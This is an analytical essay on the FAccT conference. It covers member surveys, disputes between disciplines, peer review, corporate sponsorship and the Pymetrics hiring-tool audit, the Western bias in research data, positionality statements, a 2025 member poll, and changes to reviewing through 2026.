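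One research question in "Four Years of FAccT" was whether FAccT's scholarly influence crossed between disciplines or stayed inside an intellectual echo chamber. The study's citation network contained the papers that cited FAccT research, so the authors could have sorted those papers by discipline and compared the result with another computer science conference. They used the network only to find themes. The exposure rating of 3.95 doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns ideas from other disciplines reaching FAccT's members. FAccT could be very good at exposing its members to philosophy and law while having little effect on philosophers and lawyers.

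### Disputes within the community

Forty-two people answered the open questions about criticisms and improvements. Their views ranged from broadly positive to highly negative, with most in between. Members are a much more reliable source on what is happening inside the community than on the research's effects elsewhere.

"Four Years of FAccT" found a striking divide between people focused on science and engineering, social scientists, and activists. One respondent said the divide arises because some people count gradual improvement as progress, while others think "the only meaningful progress will be revolutionary". For example, someone who wants gradual improvement can welcome a paper that reduces racial disparities in a risk score, while someone who wants courts to stop scoring defendants may think the paper makes a bad practice look respectable.

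Members on both the technical and non-technical sides felt slighted, each sensing that the conference favoured the other. One respondent had several times heard people speak with "true disdain towards engineers, as though this was commonplace and normal", and was shocked to find this at a conference about fairness. Another criticised colleagues for viewing research through an ideological prism instead of a scientific one. On the non-technical side, a respondent said the technical nature of FAccT's research had kept it apart from philosophy. Members' suggestions included two compatible requests, one to recognise the value of mathematical models and the other to recognise the value of non-technical approaches.

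Criticism was a source of tension. One person asked whether FAccT wanted to be a community that does things or one that "complains about stuff". One proposed remedy was a separate stage after a paper's acceptance, in which people could challenge its assumptions, values and agenda without affecting its publication.

#### Peer review

Several respondents wanted separate tracks and reviewer groups for different disciplines. A related complaint was that people read a handful of papers outside their field and then "think they can produce new scholarship on that basis". Expert reviewers would be more likely to catch such work. But another respondent warned that separate groups would create silos, and wanted FAccT to rise above the standards of single disciplines. For example, if only mathematicians review a paper with a theorem about error rates and a claim about discrimination law, they may miss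 a legal mistake. Adding lawyers would mean that some of the reviewers can't check the proof.

Other suggestions, which could work under either system, included clearer standards, training for new reviewers, and telling authors what expertise their reviewers have. Some respondents also objected to "over-curation" and thought FAccT should accept all work that is new, correct and within its scope. In FAccT (2026), the programme chairs still described consistent reviewing across disciplines as a challenge each year.

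#### Industry

Some respondents worried about industry's role in running the conference and setting its questions. One wanted more care in giving "key positions" to researchers from large technology companies, and another wrote that some questions are difficult to ask in industrial research. Respondents also worried that companies could gain a false sense of legitimacy by adopting the parts of the results that help affected people only minimally.

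Members' suggested remedies included stricter disclosure of funding, a clearer policy on conflicts of interest, fewer corporate researchers on the organising committee, and more support for the CRAFT sessions. Others wanted to keep industry involved, and one pointed out that it employs many good researchers. Another reason to involve them is that someone inside a company may be able to examine or change a system that outsiders can't reach. Disclosure would reduce that access very little. Restricting committee seats would address the worry about control more directly, but it would exclude people because of their employer rather than anything they had done.

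A few respondents also raised concerns about the conference's carbon footprint, the risk to junior researchers of being associated with FAccT, and the possibility that it draws people who care about values away from mainstream computer science conferences. That could leave fewer people to raise such issues at the larger conferences.

### The recommendations

Laufer and colleagues condensed the respondents' suggestions into four recommendations:

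1. The organisers should be more open about relationships with industry and about peer review.
2. The community should become more inclusive, which includes valuing different methods and kinds of contribution.
3. Researchers should work closely with practitioners and the people their research concerns.
4. Scholars should examine the assumptions they take for granted, for example by developing shared terms that people in different disciplines understand.

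The recommendations leave out the proposals that divided people most, such as separate reviewing groups and limits on corporate organisers. Openness about industry and reviewing is easier to agree on, and people could check whether the organisers had delivered it. Inclusiveness is harder to act on, because an engineer who feels despised and a philosopher who feels ignored could both support it but expect different changes.

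## What later studies and changes at the conference show, 2022–2026

At the 2022 meeting, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that technology companies had captured FAccT. This went further than the worries about industry in the survey responses. They said the conference should confront these companies with the harm their products do, but was instead certifying the companies' commitment to ethics. In support, they quoted the survey answers and cited a 2021 letter in which members objected to missing funding disclosures and to audits co-written by employees of the audited companies.

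### The audit of a hiring tool

Their main case was "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms", a 2021 FAccT paper by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues. It examined software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. An employer's successful staff complete tasks that resemble IQ questions, and Pymetrics trains a model on their answers. The model then scores applicants on how similar they are to those staff.

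Wilson's team got access to source code that outsiders normally can't see, tested the software against the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, and found that it met the standard. Under this rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if the software passes 50 of every 100 white applicants, it should pass at least 40 of every 100 black applicants.

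Pymetrics had helped fund the research and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also objected that the auditors accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness. That definition compares selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity, so software could meet it and still turn away disabled applicants. FAccT's reviewers may not have known who funded the research, because they reviewed papers without authors' names and the conference didn't require full funding disclosure at that stage. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

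The audit paper contains a partial defence. Wilson and colleagues disclosed the funding and the limits on what they had examined. They wrote that they had worked at arm's length and that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. They also needed the company's cooperation to read the code. Young and colleagues conceded that the conclusions might have been the same under other arrangements, so their case establishes a conflict of interest without showing that the results were wrong. They also disclosed a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

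For their wider claim, Young and colleagues relied on evidence from medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that company-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor. Even when the methods are sound, the slant can come from which results researchers publish and how they interpret them. A single paper can't reveal this, so detecting it at FAccT would require comparing many company-funded audits with independent ones, which Young and colleagues did not attempt.

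Young and colleagues also took their main remedy from medicine, a registry that records funding by laboratory, department and institution. They did not want to rely on each author's honesty and knowledge, because researchers are often paid from pooled funds and students in particular may not know where the money comes from. They also proposed paid focus groups with activists, open debates in the main programme, and an end to treating CRAFT sessions as a sideline.

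### Sponsors and disclosure

FAccT was already changing its funding rules. According to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, the conference dropped Google as a sponsor while it revised its policy, but still took money for 2021 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company. In 2022 the steering committee, which votes on disputed sponsors, rejected Google and Meta, while DeepMind gave $75,000.

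According to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which the conference's executive committee commissioned, companies supplied $260,000 of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022, or 71%. Sponsorship covered nearly half of all expenses. The conference spent $270,000, about as much as companies gave, on travel and accessibility grants, diversity scholarships and a community keynote. Registration fees brought in $187,000, which didn't cover even the basic costs of venue, streaming and administration. Refusing corporate money would therefore have meant finding other funders, raising fees or cutting the grants that help poorer participants attend.

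Barocas and Hildebrandt also counted 18 of the 72 steering committee members as having ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven of the 18, including Barocas, had ties to Microsoft, and the review acknowledged his conflict of interest. The review made 22 recommendations. The list of material behind them includes Young and colleagues' paper but not "Four Years of FAccT", so this evidence doesn't show that the 2022 study influenced them.

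FAccT's current rules match some of the recommendations. Its *Sponsorship Policy* includes the proposed statement that taking an organisation's money does not mean endorsing it, and FAccT publishes funding disclosures from steering committee members. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees, and can't choose how the conference spends their contributions. The conference also gives no support to sponsors' recruitment and promotional events. Young and colleagues had complained about company parties at earlier meetings, such as a lavish Facebook reception in Barcelona.

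Other proposals were adopted only in part or not at all. The reviewers wanted an online budget that listed each sponsor's contribution. The organisers instead present a projected budget at the town hall, an open meeting during the conference, and share final details on the conference's Slack, a messaging service for members. The policy includes neither the proposed 20% limit on any one sponsor's share nor a quota for industry money. The steering committee votes on a proposed sponsor only if at least two members object, whereas under the procedure Barocas and Hildebrandt described, it voted on every new sponsor. The published procedure doesn't mention excluding members who work for the proposed sponsor.

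FAccT's rules for authors do not resolve the problem that the Pymetrics audit raised. The author guide that FAccT (2026) updated in August requires only one closing statement, on the use of generative AI. Authors may add others, including a statement of competing interests, but they must leave that statement out of the version that reviewers see, to preserve anonymity. A reviewer could still assess a company-funded audit without knowing who funded it.

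### Research participants from the West

Some survey respondents had called FAccT's conversations too American. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar bias in whose data FAccT papers used. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, they kept the 128 that used data about people whose country they could identify. They compared these with an earlier analysis of CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers.

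| Participants | FAccT, 2018–2022 (128 papers) | CHI, 2016–2020 (1,076 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 84% | 76% |
| Only from non-Western countries | 7% | 18% |
| From both | 9% | 6% |

The gap of about 8 points in the first row is probably not due to chance alone (approximate 95% interval 2 to 15 points). In 63% of the FAccT papers, all participants came from the United States. But 90 of the 128 papers used only ready-made datasets, and Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit were again the most common, so the result is partly another consequence of researchers reusing the same data. Datasets that authors collected themselves were slightly less Western than ready-made ones, but Septiandri and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant.

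On the other four letters of "WEIRD", FAccT did better than CHI. For wealth, Septiandri and colleagues ranked countries by income per person and by the number of papers that studied their people, relative to population. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.35 for FAccT and 0.50 for CHI. FAccT's lower correlation can't offset the finding about American dominance, because the measure is insensitive to extreme cases. If half the American participants disappeared, the United States would keep its place in a ranking by participants, and the correlation would not change.

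The 84% also depends on which papers the researchers could classify. They had to leave out datasets such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, which covers several countries but doesn't record where each person comes from. The study also didn't cover papers without data on people, such as legal or philosophical work on other regions.

### Positionality statements

"Four Years of FAccT" recommended that scholars examine their own assumptions, and it included a positionality statement. In 2024, the conference's programme chairs recommended that all authors include one. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, read all the positionality statements in FAccT papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that their use rose dramatically after the chairs' recommendation.

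Schroeder and colleagues found that many authors listed aspects of their identity without explaining how these might have affected the research. Few considered how working for a company might affect their judgement, and some used identity to excuse what were really choices of method. Schroeder and colleagues also found thoughtful examples, but worried that a bare list encourages readers to fill in the rest with stereotypes about what members of a group think.

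The statement in *WEIRD FAccTs* illustrates the problem. Its four authors, all at Nokia Bell Labs, describe themselves as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work as academic and industry researchers, and list their fields, but they don't say how any of this shaped the analysis. A reader might guess that authors from Indonesia and Iran would be more alert to Western bias, the kind of guess Schroeder and colleagues warned about. Laufer and colleagues were more informative when they disclosed that they started out convinced that FAccT needed a wider range of work.

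The habit extends beyond FAccT. In *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, Singh, Dechant and colleagues reviewed 11 years of CHI papers and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that people often saw positionality statements as box-ticking and that authors seldom discussed their influence on the research. FAccT's current guide makes the statements optional and links to advice on their benefits and drawbacks. An increase in these statements is therefore weak evidence that members have become more reflexive.

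### An ovation and a poll

During the town hall at the 2025 meeting in Athens, a member criticised FAccT's relationship with corporate funding and received a standing ovation. Dudy and colleagues, who were there, could check how widely the community shared this view through an online vote. At a CRAFT session that week, six people had completed phrases such as "FAccT should…" and "FAccT is not doing well in…", producing 33 statements. The researchers put these on Polis, a platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on statements and add their own. By 1 August, 128 participants had voted, and there were 59 usable statements.

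| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT should not have big corporate sponsors | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| FAccT should take only the industry money it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT should cut its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| FAccT is not doing well in giving non-academics practical guidance | 41% | 17% | 42% |
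| FAccT should engage in real participatory design | 48% | 13% | 40% |
| FAccT should generate alternative forms of solidarity, such as mutual aid | 44% | 20% | 36% |

The ovation suggested much more agreement than the votes did. People who dislike a speech tend to sit quietly, and opposing a popular speaker in public takes more nerve than clicking "disagree" anonymously. The town hall and the poll also reached different people, since most voters joined after the conference. The third row helps explain the division, because members who dislike corporate money may still want the travel grants it helps pay for.

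Dudy and colleagues also reported that 72% of voters agreed with a statement calling for FAccT to scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers and to give more attention to people and topics outside the US and Europe. Voters who cared only about the second request could have agreed, so the figure is weak evidence of their views on industry.

On practical impact, Dudy and colleagues found no consensus. They counted a majority only when more than half of all voters, including those who passed, chose the same side. Among people who did take a side on practical guidance, about 7 in 10 thought FAccT was doing badly, which fits the disappointment in the 2022 survey. The many passes suggest that a lot of members didn't feel able to judge. The other two statements on impact in the table concern what the conference should do, and neither asks whether its research has changed anything. (Participatory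 design means involving the people a system will affect in designing it.)

Members were more positive about how disciplines interact. Two-thirds agreed that FAccT handles interdisciplinary exchange respectfully, and 47% disagreed that it is mostly a computer science conference, while 25% agreed. 57% passed on the question of whether the organisers act on requests from previous years.

The poll shares the survey's main weakness, low participation. Its 128 voters equal about 6.5% of the 1,966 people in the conference's general Slack channel, almost the same rate as in 2022. Dudy and colleagues collected no demographic information, and someone with several devices could have voted more than once. Early statements attracted more votes, and only nine participants returned to vote on new ones, so the six people at the first session had a large influence on the agenda.

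### A larger conference with different labels

Submissions to FAccT rose from 725 in 2024 to 812 in 2025 (FAccT, 2025), and then to 985 in 2026. The organisers accepted 325 papers in 2026, or 33%, compared with 26.8% the year before. By FAccT's count, 115 of the 325 papers focused mainly on evaluation, 78 on people's experiences and interactions with systems, 40 on power and practice, 32 on developing and deploying systems, 30 on law and policy, and 30 on normative foundations, which covers ethical questions.

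Law and policy made up 9% of the 2026 papers, close to the 9.9% that Laufer and colleagues labelled as law for 2018 to 2021. The similarity doesn't show that law's share stayed the same, because Laufer and colleagues gave each paper every label that fitted, while authors in 2026 named a single main area. A legal analysis of an audit might count under evaluation in 2026, but it would have received a law label in the earlier study. Fairness isn't one of the 2026 areas, so the counts can't show whether it still dominates. The 2025 figures aren't comparable with the 2026 ones either, because authors could choose several areas in 2025, and more than half of submissions that year included evaluation.

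The organisers didn't publish acceptance rates by area for either year, so it is still unclear whether few people submit legal work or reviewers reject it.

The programme chairs of both years said they were pursuing the "big tent" aim in FAccT's strategic plan, which is to include many disciplines and kinds of research. The plan, as Young and colleagues quote it, still excludes work without "deep engagement with the social component of problems". In 2025 the chairs broadened the list of topics, recruited reviewers from more fields and wrote training material for them, but said some kinds of work were still poorly represented. Survey respondents had asked for reviewer training and clearer standards in 2022. The chairs' reports don't mention the 2022 study, and they could have reached the same ideas independently because the problem of reviewing across disciplines was already familiar.

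The biggest change to reviewing in 2026 was that authors could revise and resubmit their papers. After 52 papers failed basic checks, reviewers assessed the other 933. The conference accepted 109 in the first round, rejected 520 and allowed three and a half weeks for revising the remaining 304. It then accepted 216 of the revised papers, which made up two-thirds of the final programme. Allowing revisions could help interdisciplinary work in particular, because a lawyer's objection to one passage need not lead to the rejection of a paper whose mathematics is sound, but nobody can tell whether it did without results by discipline.

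The revision stage also added work for reviewers, whose number fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026. The chairs admitted that some reviews weren't detailed enough. Rules that FAccT (2026) published in March let authors reply to reviews before the first decision, but only to correct errors and misunderstandings. For 2027, the organisers have moved the reply to the revision stage, where authors can explain what they changed.

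### From papers to products and rules

The later studies covered sponsors, research participants, authors' statements and members' opinions. None of them measured how FAccT research had affected products or laws, the question the 2022 survey was least able to answer. Individual cases give some idea of how varied these effects can be.

Benthall reported that companies improved their facial recognition products after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, but did not measure the change.

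Pymetrics advertised its software as "independently audited", and Young and colleagues treated this as a consequence of FAccT's decision to accept the paper on the audit. But the company page they cite is dated May 2020, before the 2021 meeting, so it is stronger evidence that Pymetrics used the audit in its marketing than that it used the conference's approval. The word "independently" was also questionable, because Wilson and colleagues, who did the audit, had a formal association with the company and privileged access to its system. Under the definition they cited, an external auditor has neither.

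Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the paper on abstraction traps, gave a keynote called "Are we winning yet?" at the 2025 meeting. In the abstract, published by the Brown University centre he directs (CNTR, 2025), he wrote that AI governance had moved from a "speculative thought experiment" to a field of real policy experiments. He thought the community needed both criticism of existing structures and workable ways to act, and asked what it would mean to succeed or fail in shaping governance.

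Whether the Pymetrics audit succeeded depends on whose situation is supposed to improve. It succeeded if use by a company counts as success. Judging whether job applicants were better off would require finding out who got hired, who was wrongly turned away and whether they could challenge the decision, none of which the four-fifths rule measures.
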